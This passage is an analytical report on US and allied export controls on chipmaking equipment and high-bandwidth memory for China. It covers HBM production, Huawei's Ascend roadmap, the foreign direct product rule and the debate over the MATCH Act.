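The foreign toolmakers say their Chinese revenue pays for the research that keeps them ahead. That revenue is large enough for the argument to be taken seriously. By the committee's figures, Lam earned about $6.3 billion in China in fiscal 2024, or 42% of its revenue, and Tokyo Electron earned about $5.8 billion. If Lam's research budget fell in proportion to its revenue, losing all its Chinese sales would cut the budget by 42%, or by 21% if customers elsewhere replaced half of those sales.

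Toolmakers' executives have sometimes been less worried. ASML's finance chief said in 2024 that the company bases its sales forecasts on world demand for wafers, regardless of which country makes them. KLA's chief executive made a similar point about customers who moved their investment out of China. ASML's recent results support this view. China provided 36% of ASML's sales in 2024 but only 19% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to the Hindustan Times, and ASML still had a record third quarter. Applied Materials and Tokyo Electron depend more on China, so they have more to lose.

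Khan expects factories elsewhere to buy the machines instead, which is more convincing for advanced chips than for older ones. CSIS notes that many foreign chipmakers are reluctant to invest in older nodes because they fear a glut of Chinese chips. If governments banned sales to China of equipment for those nodes, the toolmakers might wait years for new customers, and Chinese competitors would take over their business in China much sooner.

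## High-bandwidth memory and chip packaging

An AI accelerator needs logic dies, high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and a package that joins them. Chinese companies are weak at making HBM but fairly strong at packaging. In December 2024, the United States restricted exports of HBM.

### Why the processor waits

A chatbot writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, the processor uses every active parameter of the model. A large model has far too many of these to keep on the logic die, so the processor has to fetch them all from memory again for the next token.

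Suppose a model has 70 billion parameters of one byte each, or 70 GB, and the chip must read all of them to generate each token. Huawei's Ascend 950DT can read 4 terabytes a second, so this takes 17.5 milliseconds. The arithmetic requires about two operations per parameter, or 140 billion in all. The chip can do a million billion operations a second at this precision, so the arithmetic takes 0.14 milliseconds and the processor works for less than 1% of the time. Doubling the memory bandwidth would therefore nearly double the speed at which the model generates text, while doubling the arithmetic speed would barely change it.

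The table applies the same calculation to four chips, using bandwidths from Epoch AI.

| Chip | Memory bandwidth | Time to read 70 GB | Most tokens per second for one user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 1.6 TB/s | 44 ms | 23 |
| Ascend 950DT | 4 TB/s | 17.5 ms | 57 |
| Nvidia B300 | 8 TB/s | 8.8 ms | 114 |
| Nvidia Rubin | 22 TB/s | 3.2 ms | 314 |

Operators waste less of the processor by serving many users at once, because the chip can then fetch the parameters once for all of them. On the 950DT, the arithmetic would take as long as the fetch at about 125 users. But the chip also has to read stored data for each user's conversation separately, so long conversations need bandwidth however many people share the chip.

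Reading a prompt depends much less on memory speed than writing a response does, because the chip can process all the prompt's tokens together. A 2,000-token prompt needs about 280 ms of arithmetic for the same 17.5 ms of fetching from memory. Engineers call the reading stage prefill and the writing stage decode.

### How HBM is made

HBM is fast mainly because it has so many wires. An HBM3 stack has 1,024 data wires, compared with 64 in an ordinary memory module. Each carries up to 6.4 billion bits a second, for a total of up to 819 GB a second. A thousand wires are practical only if the memory sits right beside the processor, and stacking the dies fits more memory into that small space.

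1. **Making the dies.** Each DRAM cell stores one bit as a charge in a tiny capacitor, with a transistor to control access. HBM dies are larger than ordinary DRAM dies and have to perform better, so fewer of them pass the electrical test.
2. **Connecting front to back.** An etching machine makes deep holes in the silicon. Deposition machines line the holes and fill them with copper, to form through-silicon vias (TSVs).
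3. **Thinning.** The factory glues the wafer to a carrier and grinds its back until the silicon is only tens of micrometres thick. A "reveal etch" then removes the last of the silicon over the copper.
4. **Stacking and bonding.** The factory cuts up the wafer and stacks eight or twelve good dies on a base die, which manages the stack and connects it to the processor. Tiny solder bumps join each die to the next.
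5. **Packaging.** A packaging plant places the finished stack beside the logic dies on the interposer.

SK Hynix melts the solder for the whole stack at once and fills the gaps between the dies with liquid resin. Chen and Li report in *CXMT adopts SK Hynix's MR-MUF tech to close China's HBM gap* that CXMT planned to use the same method for HBM3. The usual alternative is to put a film between the dies and press each one down with heat.

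Thin dies crack and warp, and one bad bond can ruin the whole stack. Wang, Xie and Patel (2026) estimate in *China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents* that 35% of CXMT's HBM3 dies work and that 70% of its eight-die stacks survive assembly, for an overall yield of about 25%. If all the assembly losses come from adding layers, each layer is added successfully about 95.6% of the time. At that rate, only 59% of twelve-die stacks would survive.

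CXMT seems to have more trouble making good dies than stacking them. Wang and colleagues estimate that it loses 65% of its dies before stacking and 30% of its stacks afterwards, whereas mature production of ordinary DRAM of this generation loses 10–15% of dies. They still call stacking the major obstacle, and Tom's Hardware's *Chinese semiconductor industry gears up for domestic HBM3 production* also expects assembly to limit supply.

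China has more experience with the final packaging. Foreign chip companies have outsourced assembly to firms such as JCET, Tongfu and Huatian for decades, and CXMT works closely with Tongfu. JCET has shown a packaging design for HBM3E, the generation after HBM3, with 960 GB/s of bandwidth per stack, but it can't make the memory itself (Wccftech, *China’s Premiere Memory Maker Hits HBM3 Roadblock*).

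### The control of December 2024

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* (2024) put HBM on the control list as entry 3A090.c. The bureau's reasoning was that Chinese AI chips relied on imported HBM, so cutting off the memory would slow China's efforts to make its own accelerators. The entry covers memory with

bandwidth ÷ footprint > 2 GB per second per mm²

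A stack that covers 110 mm² reaches the limit of 2 GB/s per mm² at 220 GB/s. HBM3 supplies 819 GB/s, more than three times that amount, and every HBM stack in production at the time exceeded the limit. A phone's memory package might supply 77 GB/s from 150 mm², a density of about 0.5 GB/s per mm². BIS chose density because a limit on bandwidth alone would have let buyers use more, smaller stacks. The entry also applies to custom designs that don't follow the industry's HBM standards.

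Exporters need a licence to send high-bandwidth memory to China, with a presumption of denial if the recipient is Chinese-owned. The foreign direct product rule extends this requirement to stacks made in South Korea. Once a packaging plant has joined the memory to a processor, the rules for processors apply to the combined product instead.

An exception allows some sales of memory below 3.3 GB/s per mm². An early HBM2 stack, with 256 GB/s from about 92 mm², would qualify at 2.8 GB/s per mm². The seller must be American or from certain allied countries, and must ship directly to the packaging plant. If the plant is Chinese, it must send the finished chips back to the seller, who counts the stacks. If more than 1% are missing, the seller has to resolve the discrepancy before shipping anything else to those customers, or report it to BIS within 60 days.

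The rule also changed which DRAM factories count as advanced. The old test was a half-pitch of 18 nm or less. The December 2024 version instead asked whether the memory had either

- a cell area below 0.0019 square micrometres, or
- more than 0.288 gigabits per mm².

The first number is close to the old limit expressed as a cell area. A standard DRAM cell covers six times the square of the half-pitch, so at 18 nm it measures 1,944 square nanometres (0.0019 square micrometres). But a more compact cell might cover only four times the square. At a half-pitch of 20 nm, it would measure 0.0016 square micrometres, small enough to be controlled under the new limit even though the old one didn't cover it.

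The density test applies to the whole stack, so a factory can't escape the rule by making HBM from older DRAM. A 16 GB stack with a footprint of 110 mm² holds 128 gigabits, or 1.16 gigabits per mm², which is four times the limit. In January 2025 BIS extended one of its foreign direct product rules to equipment for any advanced DRAM factory in China, whether or not the owner is on the Entity List.

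The December rule restricts several tools for making HBM:

- **Via etchers** that make holes at least ten times as deep as they are wide, at more than 7 micrometres a minute and with less than 2% variation. At 7 micrometres a minute, a hole 50 micrometres deep takes about seven minutes.
- **Reveal etchers** that correct for uneven grinding and stop at a precise thickness.
- **DRAM tools**, including the deep-hole etchers described earlier and machines that coat the holes for capacitors with special insulators. One entry covers coating holes more than 200 times as deep as they are wide, which future three-dimensional DRAM will need.
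- **Design software** for packages with several chips, if it can handle complex 3D layouts and simulate electrical interference.

Much of the equipment for later steps is easier to buy. Epoch AI lists the controls on tools for stacking chips.

| Step | Leading toolmakers | Under export control? |
|---|---|---|
| Etching vias | Lam Research, Tokyo Electron | Lam's tools only |
| Filling vias | Applied Materials, Lam, Tokyo Electron | Yes |
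| Thinning | DISCO, Accretech | Limited |
| Cutting up the wafer | DISCO, Panasonic and others | No |
| Bonding whole wafers | EV Group | No |
| Bonding single dies without solder | Besi, Applied Materials | No |
| Checking the bonds | KLA, Onto Innovation, Camtek | No |

### The stockpile and CXMT's ramp

BIS published the rule on 2 December 2024, but companies didn't have to comply with the HBM controls until 31 December, and shipments already under way on 6 January could still arrive until 3 February. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese buyers stockpiled more than 10 million foreign HBM stacks, perhaps 13 million, before the controls took effect, mostly in the last few months of 2024. It assumes that Huawei got 80% of them.

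CXMT couldn't have come close to supplying that many. If an HBM die measures 120 mm², a wafer holds about 589 of them, ignoring losses at the edges. At Wang and colleagues' yields, that is enough for 18 finished stacks. CXMT was using about 5,000 wafers a month for HBM at the end of 2025, enough for 90,000 stacks a month, so the stockpile equalled more than nine years of its output at that rate. The stockpiled stacks were older and held only 16 GB each, but Huawei could use them in its Ascend 910C. Epoch AI expects them to run out in 2026.

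The next table gives Wang and colleagues' projections for CXMT. The last column assumes that each wafer will still yield 18 stacks, though yields should improve with practice.

| End of year | HBM wafers per month | Share of CXMT's wafers | Stacks per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 5,000 | 2% | 90,000 |
| 2026 | 30,000 | 9% | 540,000 |
| 2027 | 55,000 | 13% | 990,000 |
| 2028 | 100,000 | 20% | 1.8 million |

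Estimates for 2026 differ. Newsquawk's *China's CXMT plans to mass-produce 12-high HBM next year* cites a South Korean report that CXMT is already converting about 20% of its DRAM output to HBM, which would be about 70,000 wafers a month. Wang and colleagues' estimate is safer to use because they checked it against CXMT's filings, which attribute about 99% of its 2025 revenue to ordinary memory.

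CXMT also seems to be behind its own schedule for HBM3, although it began making HBM2 well ahead of its target, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's CXMT begins mass-producing HBM2 memory well ahead of schedule*. CXMT aimed to launch HBM3 in the first half of 2026, and DIGITIMES reported in October 2025 that it had delivered samples to Huawei. Wccftech later reported that CXMT hadn't yet placed orders for mass production, and in June Wang and colleagues found that it was still struggling to supply eight-die stacks reliably. They think it may skip HBM3 in favor of HBM3E, which Chinese chip designers would prefer. The South Korean report gives a more optimistic forecast, with mass production of eight-die HBM3 in 2026 and twelve-die stacks in 2027.

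CXMT has a financial reason to move slowly on HBM. A wafer of ordinary DRAM yields more than three times as many bits as a wafer of HBM and earns a higher margin. A worldwide memory shortage has raised prices so much that CXMT's gross margin reached 87% in the second quarter of 2026, according to TrendForce's *CXMT Gross Margin Hits 87% in Q2 to Rival Memory Giants* (2026). The prospectus for CXMT's stock-market listing didn't mention HBM. Wang and colleagues expect the Chinese government to push the company towards HBM anyway, and their projection for 2028 depends on that.

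The lack of EUV machines is less of an obstacle in DRAM than in logic chips. CXMT can in theory make its next generation of DRAM without EUV, as Micron did, though with more difficulty. CXMT also got its basic technology from abroad before the controls, by licensing patents that had belonged to Qimonda, a German memory maker that went bankrupt in 2009, and hiring one of Qimonda's senior engineers. CXMT's ordinary memory is now good enough for Huawei's expensive phones, where Ahmad and Wagner found it alongside Samsung's.

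### One processor, two kinds of memory

Huawei has adapted to the shortage by selling the Ascend 950 in two versions with the same logic dies. The 950PR has 128 GB of memory at 1.6 TB/s, and the 950DT has up to 144 GB at 4 TB/s.

Huawei's 950PR chip probably uses something close to LPDDR, the memory found in phones, which CXMT already makes in large quantities. Epoch AI bases this view partly on a purported photograph, in which the memory sits too far from the logic dies to be HBM. Huawei calls the memory custom and hasn't confirmed that it resembles LPDDR. The 950PR has only half the memory bandwidth of the older 910C.

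That is a serious handicap for writing answers but a small one for reading prompts. By the earlier calculation, the 950PR takes 44 ms to fetch the 70 GB model, while a 2,000-token prompt keeps its processor busy for 280 ms. A data centre can use 950PRs to read prompts and pass the results to 950DTs to write the answers, which saves the scarce HBM for the work that needs it. Nvidia also sells a processor with cheaper memory that runs at 1.6 TB/s, so the split makes some sense even for a company that can buy all the HBM it wants.

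Epoch AI expects about 750,000 950PR chips in 2026 and only 240,000 950DT chips with Chinese HBM. Those 950DTs probably have 96 GB each, from four stacks. For the chip to reach 4 TB/s, each stack has to supply 1 TB/s, more than the 819 GB/s of standard HBM3. This fits with Wang and colleagues' report that Huawei and CXMT are developing custom HBM that doesn't follow the industry standard.

### More silicon in each package

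Packaging can also make up for weaker transistors. Huawei plans to double its chips' performance in each of the next two generations, which would make the Ascend 970, planned for late 2028, four times as fast as the 950. SMIC's next process will probably fit only about 20% more transistors into the same area. If the rest of the gain had to come from extra silicon, the 970 would need about 3.3 times the logic area of the 950 (4 ÷ 1.2), or about 2,700 mm² instead of 800 mm². Better designs and faster clocks could reduce that area.

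A package can combine several dies to reach a size that no single die can. The packaging plant can test the dies first and use only good ones, so a larger package doesn't need larger, low-yielding dies. But it has more parts that must be placed correctly. If each placement succeeds 99% of the time, a package with two logic dies and four HBM stacks is assembled correctly 94% of the time. With twice as many parts, that falls to 89%, and each failure destroys twice as much silicon and scarce HBM.

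Nvidia can also use larger packages, and its chips have better transistors. Nvidia's supplier, TSMC, plans to enlarge its biggest packages from 5.5 times the maximum die area in 2026 to 14 times in 2028. Larger packages will help Huawei improve on its own chips, but they are unlikely to give it an advantage over Nvidia when TSMC's packages are growing so fast.

### LogicFolding

Huawei's longer-term plan, which it calls LogicFolding, is to stack logic dies. Other companies already stack chips, but usually with a different function on each layer, such as a processor above a cache. Huawei wants to split a single block of logic between two layers. A signal that would have crossed the die on a long wire can then take a short connection to the other layer. Shorter wires cause less delay and need fewer amplifying circuits along them.

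LogicFolding needs hybrid bonding because the solder bumps in HBM are too large and too far apart. In hybrid bonding, the factory polishes two surfaces extremely flat and joins their copper pads directly. YMTC, the Chinese storage-memory maker, already uses hybrid bonding in its products. But memory runs fairly cool and tolerates defects, while an AI processor gives off hundreds of watts. Stacking puts more of that heat into the same area, and one layer obstructs the other's cooling.

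Huawei will therefore start with phones. For its first folded phone chip, planned for 2026, it reports 54% more transistors per unit of area, 41% less power and a 13% higher top speed. A phone chip uses perhaps 10 W, and its small size helps the yield. In Epoch AI's example, a 137 mm² phone die has a yield of 70%. If the factory bonds whole wafers together, it can't choose which dies to pair, so only about half the pairs (0.7 × 0.7) have two good dies. At the same defect density, a 400 mm² Ascend die has a yield of 35%, and only 12% of the pairs would work. Bonding tested dies one by one would avoid most of that loss but take longer.

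Huawei's first folded Ascend chip isn't due until 2030. By counting the transistors in every layer, Huawei aims to match the density of a 1.4 nm process in 2031. Ahmad and Wagner recalculated the roadmap using a common measure of density and applied Huawei's way of counting layers to an AMD processor. The Nvidia figure below is Epoch AI's estimate.

| Chip or process | Year | Layers of logic counted | Million transistors per mm² |
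|---|---|---|---|
| SMIC N+3 | 2025 | 1 | 113 |
| AMD MI450X | 2026 | 2 | 460 |
| Nvidia Feynman | 2028 | 2 | Over 500 |
| Huawei roadmap | 2030 | Probably 2 | 215 |
| Huawei roadmap | 2031 | 2 or more | 295 |

Huawei's own figures are higher, at 292 for 2030 and 400 for 2031. These and its figure for 2025 are all about 36% above Ahmad and Wagner's, which suggests that the two versions describe the same plan with different measures of density.

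The AMD figure of 460 million transistors per mm² is a theoretical maximum. It adds the densities of the two manufacturing processes, as if both layers were full of tightly packed logic. In an earlier AMD accelerator, the lower layer held mostly cache and connections, so the real density is probably well below that. But the upper layer alone, at about 236 million per mm², is denser than Huawei's entire planned 2030 stack.

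Ahmad and Wagner suggest that the jump in 2031 would require a third layer, some EUV or much denser printing with immersion scanners. Denser printing could be enough. Two full layers of their hypothetical N+4 process would give 276 million transistors per mm², and two of N+5 would give 327 million. Huawei's target lies between them, so Huawei could reach it without a Chinese EUV machine, but only if SMIC masters a difficult new process and Huawei folds nearly the whole chip. The transistors would still be 5–7 nm class, and the chip would use more power and cost more than a true 1.4 nm chip.

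Design software is another obstacle because ordinary programs don't divide a block of logic between layers. Researchers at Peking University have announced a prototype that does.

Chinese companies can still import most of the bonding equipment. Besi, which leads in machines for bonding single dies, made 45% of its sales in China in the last quarter of 2025, up from about 27% in the first half of the year. Those figures cover all its products, so they don't show how many hybrid bonders went to China or whether any were for Huawei. China is also developing its own hybrid bonders, and Naura presented one in March 2026. Export controls on bonders could still slow LogicFolding, but they would need European cooperation or American rules that cover more foreign-made equipment, because Besi is Dutch and EV Group, which leads in bonding whole wafers, is Austrian.

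## How the rules reach foreign makers, and where they leak

Many companies that build chip-making machines are outside the United States. The US government can restrict their exports by claiming authority over the machines under American law, or by persuading other governments to restrict them. It has mostly combined the two, exempting allies from some of its rules and relying on the allies' own controls. The MATCH Act, a bill now before Congress, would give those allies a deadline to match American restrictions.

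### From Huawei's phones to chip-making machines

The foreign direct product rule is decades old, but it attracted little attention until BIS used it against Huawei. After BIS put Huawei on the Entity List in 2019, American companies needed licences to supply it. TSMC could still make Huawei's chips in Taiwan, because they contained too little American material to fall under the de minimis rule. In May 2020 BIS extended the licence requirement to chips that Huawei designed and foreign factories made with American equipment. Huawei could still buy standard phone chips designed by other companies, so in August BIS covered those too.

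TSMC stopped supplying Huawei that September, although Huawei had provided about 14% of its revenue in 2019. TSMC had little choice, because it couldn't run its factories without American tools.

In December 2024 BIS applied the same idea to the machines themselves. Suppose ASML builds an immersion scanner in Veldhoven, its home town in the Netherlands, for a factory in Shanghai. The sale needs an American licence under this rule only if it meets all four of these conditions:

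1. The rule lists that type of machine. It lists the more accurate immersion scanners.
2. The machine is a product of American technology, or contains a chip from a factory that uses American tools. Any scanner's electronics contain such chips.
3. The machine is going to China or another country under an American arms embargo.
4. The machine is not leaving from an exempt country. BIS exempts 33 countries, including the Netherlands and Japan.

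ASML's scanner meets the first three conditions but not the last, so ASML needs a Dutch licence instead of an American one. The same exemption applies to Tokyo Electron in Japan. A South Korean company selling a listed machine would need an American licence, and so would an American toolmaker shipping from a factory in Malaysia or Singapore. A companion rule, with the same exemption, covers more types of machines sold to certain firms on the Entity List.

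BIS can also restrict the work Americans do. Its October 2022 rules required them to get a licence before helping an advanced Chinese chip factory, even if they worked for a foreign company. ASML told its American staff to stop serving customers in China. A year later BIS exempted Americans who work for companies based in the United States or certain allied countries.

The country exemption leaves allied governments in charge of their own companies, but their rules don't have to match the American ones exactly, and the differences can matter a lot. According to House Select Committee data, American toolmakers' sales to already-restricted Chinese companies fell from 2022 to 2024, while ASML's and Tokyo Electron's rose sharply. Nearly all of this happened before the December 2024 rule, but the exemption left it to the Dutch and Japanese governments to regulate later sales of this kind by their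 companies.

### Agreements outside Wassenaar

New Wassenaar controls need every member's agreement, and Russia had strong reason to refuse after it invaded Ukraine in 2022 and many of the other members imposed sanctions on it. Even a successful proposal might have achieved little, because members agree on which goods to list but each government decides for itself whether to grant a licence, and the lists don't single out China.

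In January 2023, American, Dutch and Japanese officials therefore reached an informal deal in Washington. They published no text, and the Dutch and Japanese governments then wrote their own control lists. A deal among three countries was enough because their companies had such a large share of the market.

But outsiders can't check whether a government is keeping an unpublished promise, and the three sets of rules still differ. *Goodlander Helps Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Tighten Controls on Sensitive Chipmaking Equipment*, a press release from the office of Rep. Goodlander, who supports the MATCH Act, argues that allies haven't fully matched the American controls and that China exploits the gaps.

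### Affiliates, neighbours and shared recipes

Some leaks would remain even if every government controlled the same machines. The simplest is for a listed firm to buy through a subsidiary with a different name. On 29 September 2025 BIS extended the Entity List's restrictions to any company at least 50% owned by listed firms, counting their stakes together. If one listed firm owns 30% of a company and another owns 25%, the restrictions apply because the total is 55%. They don't apply at 49%, so a listed firm could sell a few shares and keep effective control, although BIS told exporters to treat a large minority stake as a warning sign.

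The affiliate rule was in force for six weeks. After China announced much wider rare-earth controls in October, the two governments agreed to suspend their new measures for a year. BIS suspended the rule from 10 November 2025 to 9 November 2026, after which it would return unless BIS extended the suspension.

Ownership rules don't help much when the same company owns both an ordinary factory and an advanced one. Suppose a 28 nm factory stands next to a 7 nm factory. A toolmaker may be able to sell the 28 nm factory an etcher that works equally well at both nodes. Moving the etcher next door would be an in-country transfer, which can require a licence, but the owner could instead carry wafers from the 7 nm factory to the etcher and back. In December 2024 BIS told exporters to be suspicious of an ordinary factory with a physical connection to an advanced one. That warning helps only if the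 toolmaker knows about the connection and asks what it is for.

Know-how is even harder to control. If SMIC licenses its 7 nm-class processes to Hua Hong, as Ahmad and Wagner say the government has directed, no machine has to cross a border. American law covers the transfer only if the know-how is subject to US rules, for example because it includes an American toolmaker's confidential recipe. BIS would also have trouble detecting a transfer made through conversations between two companies in Shanghai.

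Hua Hong would still need machines, but it already makes 28 nm chips, so it has some suitable ones. SMIC's recipes could also help it avoid many of the failed wafers that SMIC produced while developing them. The end-use rule would apply once toolmakers knew that a Hua Hong factory was making advanced chips. Until then, Hua Hong could keep ordering some machines as an ordinary chipmaker.

### Yearly licences for Korean plants

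Samsung makes a large share of its storage memory in Xi'an, China, and SK Hynix makes much of its DRAM in Wuxi. If the United States cut off tools to these foreign-owned factories, it would damage two allied companies and the world's memory supply. In October 2023 BIS gave the plants open-ended permission to receive most American equipment without individual licences.

BIS withdrew this permission with effect from 31 December 2025. It said it intended to grant licences that would let the companies run their existing plants, but not expand capacity or upgrade technology. It then approved licences for 2026. A yearly licence lets BIS check what a plant is ordering and block equipment for a newer process. It also gives Washington something to bargain with every year, and makes it harder for Samsung to plan a factory that it expects to run for decades.

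### The MATCH Act

The *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* would write many of these controls into law. It would apply a countrywide control to the most important machines, whoever the buyer, and restrict almost any equipment going to certain Chinese factories.

Immersion lithography is the bill's main target. A House version from June 2026, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), takes the existing American entry for less accurate immersion scanners and removes the overlay limit. Factories making 28 nm chips would therefore lose access to new immersion scanners, as would SMIC's advanced lines. The ban also covers all the equipment in two of the main entries on the American control list. The bill's original text also named cryogenic etching tools, but lawmakers removed that blanket ban in April, according to Tom's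 Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*.

Officials could add other machines if no Chinese company makes a comparable one in high volume. The U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026) sensibly treats a Chinese tool as comparable only if an advanced chipmaker outside China would be at least as willing to buy it as the market leader's. A cheap but unreliable machine wouldn't qualify.

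The two versions treat Chinese companies differently. The Senate bill names SMIC, Huawei, Hua Hong and the memory makers CXMT and YMTC as firms that warrant comprehensive controls. The June House text instead refers to a 2022 law that deals with SMIC, CXMT and YMTC, and adds any Chinese toolmaker and any factory making advanced chips. Under that wording, a Hua Hong factory would not fall under the second set of restrictions until officials established that it made advanced chips, which would leave some of the gap that SMIC's know-how could open.

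Both versions exempt existing factories, but not new ones, from the countrywide controls as long as their owners are based outside China and the other countries of concern, so neither would automatically shut down Samsung's Xi'an plant.

| | Senate bill, April 2026 | House text, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Officials must list the machines and factories within | 60 days | 90 days |
| Allies have to act within | 150 days | 240 days |
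| Possible extension | 90 days | 60 days |
| Licences for sales | Policy of denial | Presumption of denial |
| Licences for servicing | Policy of denial | Required, with a less clear standard |

If an ally missed the deadline, the Commerce Department would have to extend American controls to its companies. Officials could use the foreign direct product rule or restrict what a foreign company does with essential American parts. The second method would be powerful against ASML, whose subsidiary Cymer makes light sources in San Diego for its DUV scanners. Once the ally adopted equivalent controls, officials could lift the American ones, but would have to restore them if the ally later weakened its rules. The House text would expire after five years.

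If the president signed the bill on 20 December 2026, the Senate version would give allies until 19 May 2027, or 17 August with the extension. The House version would give them until 17 August, or 16 October with the extension. At the 2024 rate of about 90 immersion scanners a year, Chinese factories could buy about 59 more by 17 August, or 74 by 16 October. The Dutch government, which opposes the law, could prevent this stockpiling by refusing licences.

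### Its path through Congress

On 22 April the House Foreign Affairs Committee took up a revised text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026). The committee approved the bill 36 to 8, according to an unsigned summary, *Bolting the door on China's chipmaking machines*. In June the bill's sponsor, Michael Baumgartner, proposed adding it to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century.

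*Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China's Access To Chipmaking Tools* (Zhang, 2026) reports that the chairmen of three House committees called on 12 November for the defence bill to include it. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, first signalled his support on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Bloomberg's Eastland reports that House and Senate leaders had already agreed and that Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval the sponsors needed. The package also includes two bills on AI chips, one restricting sales and the other requiring a way to track exported chips.

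The negotiators made one notable concession, which was to let foreign toolmakers service restricted machines in China with American permission instead of forbidding it outright. This may matter less than it seems. The April House substitute already required a licence instead of imposing a policy of denial, but both it and the June text require officials to certify that servicing applications face the "same standard" as sales, which is a presumption of denial. If the final law keeps that clause, ASML could apply for permission and still rarely get it.

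The Dutch government rejected the concession the next day, according to Trading Center's *ASML, l’Olanda respinge il compromesso USA sul MATCH Act*. The MATCH Act was not law as of 5 December. Congress was aiming for a final vote on the defence bill before the holidays, 葉 (2026) reports in *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝*. The Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, planned to raise the matter with President Trump at the G20 summit in Miami on 14–15 December, according to 聯合新聞網's *美限制ASML銷陸 荷總理批：不明智*.

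### What ASML's engineers do

The servicing clause matters because a sales ban doesn't affect the immersion scanners that China already has. These scanners need regular maintenance because parts of the laser wear out, the lens warms up and distorts the image slightly, and the film of water can leave droplets or bubbles that spoil the pattern. ASML's engineers replace parts, recalibrate the stages and sensors, and update the software that corrects small errors. The House text defines servicing broadly enough to cover all of this work, as well as remote advice and training.

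A neglected scanner may keep running while its overlay gets worse. Suppose a layer works if it lands within 6 nm of its target, and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 nm. About 99.7% of the dies would pass. If wear raises the standard deviation to 3 nm, 95.4% would pass. The losses compound over multiple layers, so with twelve equally demanding layers, the share of dies that pass every layer would fall from 97% to 57%.

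The Hindustan Times reports that industry insiders put the yield of advanced chips made with older scanners at about 40%, compared with the usual 80%. In this example, worse overlay would reduce that yield from 40% to about 24%. If breakdowns also cut the scanners' working time from 90% to 60%, the factory would make 39% as many good chips as before.

Bernstein analysts also thought the original bill would make maintenance nearly impossible and could freeze China's advanced chip-making capacity at its current level, according to Liberal.gr's *Η Νομοθεσία MATCH μπλοκάρει τις φιλοδοξίες της Κίνας στους ημιαγωγούς*.

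Losing servicing might hurt AI chip production less than the rest of the industry, though. Huawei's planned production needs only a small share of China's immersion scanners, so factories could strip some of the others for parts and give the best machines to SMIC's advanced lines. Makers of ordinary chips would then suffer first. A pseudonymous lithography veteran told the Hindustan Times that the machines would probably pass to Shanghai Aishengna, a Chinese lithography company. It could hire ASML's local staff, take the scanners apart and study their data. That might keep some scanners running and would also help China build its own.

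### The case for and against

The sponsors' best argument is that the current rules depend too much on what buyers say they will do with a machine. Supporters told Broadband Breakfast (*Bipartisan Bill Targets China's Access to U.S. Semiconductor Technology*, 2026) that the bill would stop the five Chinese firms from buying equipment for older plants and moving it to advanced ones. A countrywide ban would make a hidden owner, a neighbouring factory or a false declaration much less useful. It wouldn't stop know-how from spreading within China, but the factories that received it would have more trouble buying machines.

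They also want foreign toolmakers to face the same limits as American ones. This aim is partly commercial, as the House text makes fairly clear by forbidding officials from using the extension in ways that would harm American companies' technology leadership relative to allied companies. Unequal rules are also a security problem, because Chinese buyers can switch to less restricted suppliers.

Dutch officials object mainly to Washington making the decision for them. The government told Politico that the bill's reach was unacceptable between partners (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). Jetten calls the bill unnecessary given the existing rules and agreements. The Dutch parliament and cabinet have both written to Congress (Omroep Brabant, *Ook kabinet stuurt Amerikanen brandbrief over beperkingen ASML*). The bill would reverse a 2024 arrangement in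 which the Netherlands took over from the United States the licensing of two scanner models.

Global Times' *US bid to extend China tech curbs comes at allies' expense* quotes the European Union's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, as saying that controls between allies must be "agreed, not imposed", and that European controls have "no leakage". The second claim is hard to accept if leakage includes legal sales that help a restricted company, because SMIC makes 7 nm-class chips with ASML scanners. European exporters may have obeyed every rule, but if so, the rules probably allowed more than regulators wanted.

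The trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament that the bill could leave ASML unable to do any business in China (Quell, 2026, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*). ASML expects China to provide about 20% of its sales in 2026, down from 29.1% in 2025. JPMorgan expects a milder effect, with the proposed controls cutting ASML's 2028 revenue by about 10%, 葉 reports. A loss of that size would hurt ASML because it has a large research budget, but the company would probably survive comfortably.

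ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, argues that the restrictions would speed up Chinese competition, a concern critics also raise about tool bans in general. Chinese experts quoted by the state-run Global Times make a similar argument, and Xin Qiang of Fudan University adds that extraterritorial rules undermine trust between the United States and its allies. Beijing benefits from disagreement between Washington and its allies, but the damage to trust is real. Washington needs Dutch and Japanese officials to inspect shipments and investigate front companies, and they may do so less carefully if their governments resent the rules.

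If the bill passes, the Netherlands says it will look for ways to resist its application. ASML could then face conflicting orders from two governments. The United States could withhold American parts that ASML needs, but American chipmakers need ASML's machines to make their most advanced chips. Jetten declined to say whether the Netherlands would use that dependence as leverage, but said it had to be prepared for everything. Carrying out either threat would be damaging, so a negotiated Dutch restriction seems more likely than a complete break. The White House has given European officials little help, telling them that the bill was Congress's idea, according to Digi24's *Europa, în fața unui nou conflict comercial cu SUA*. Pete Ricketts, the bill's lead sponsor in the Senate, has refused to change it to protect European industry.

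## How far the controls slow AI computing power

Export controls might slow China's production of AI chips, reduce the total computing power that Chinese companies can use, or hold back their AI models. One of these effects can occur without the others. If there were no controls, Chinese companies would probably buy far more Nvidia chips and Huawei would have fewer customers, so the controls may have raised Chinese chip production while reducing the total computing power that Chinese companies can use.

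Measuring any of these effects requires comparing China with a China that never faced controls, which nobody can observe. Most published figures instead compare China with the United States, but American companies would probably be ahead even without the controls because they spend more. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) cites Goldman Sachs projections that the five largest American cloud companies would spend about $764 billion in 2026, mainly on AI infrastructure, against $102 billion for Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance. If every dollar bought the same amount of computing, the American companies would get about 7.5 times as much for their money. But Chinese companies might spend more if they could buy better chips, so the controls may have caused part of the spending gap too.

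### From memory to chips to computing power

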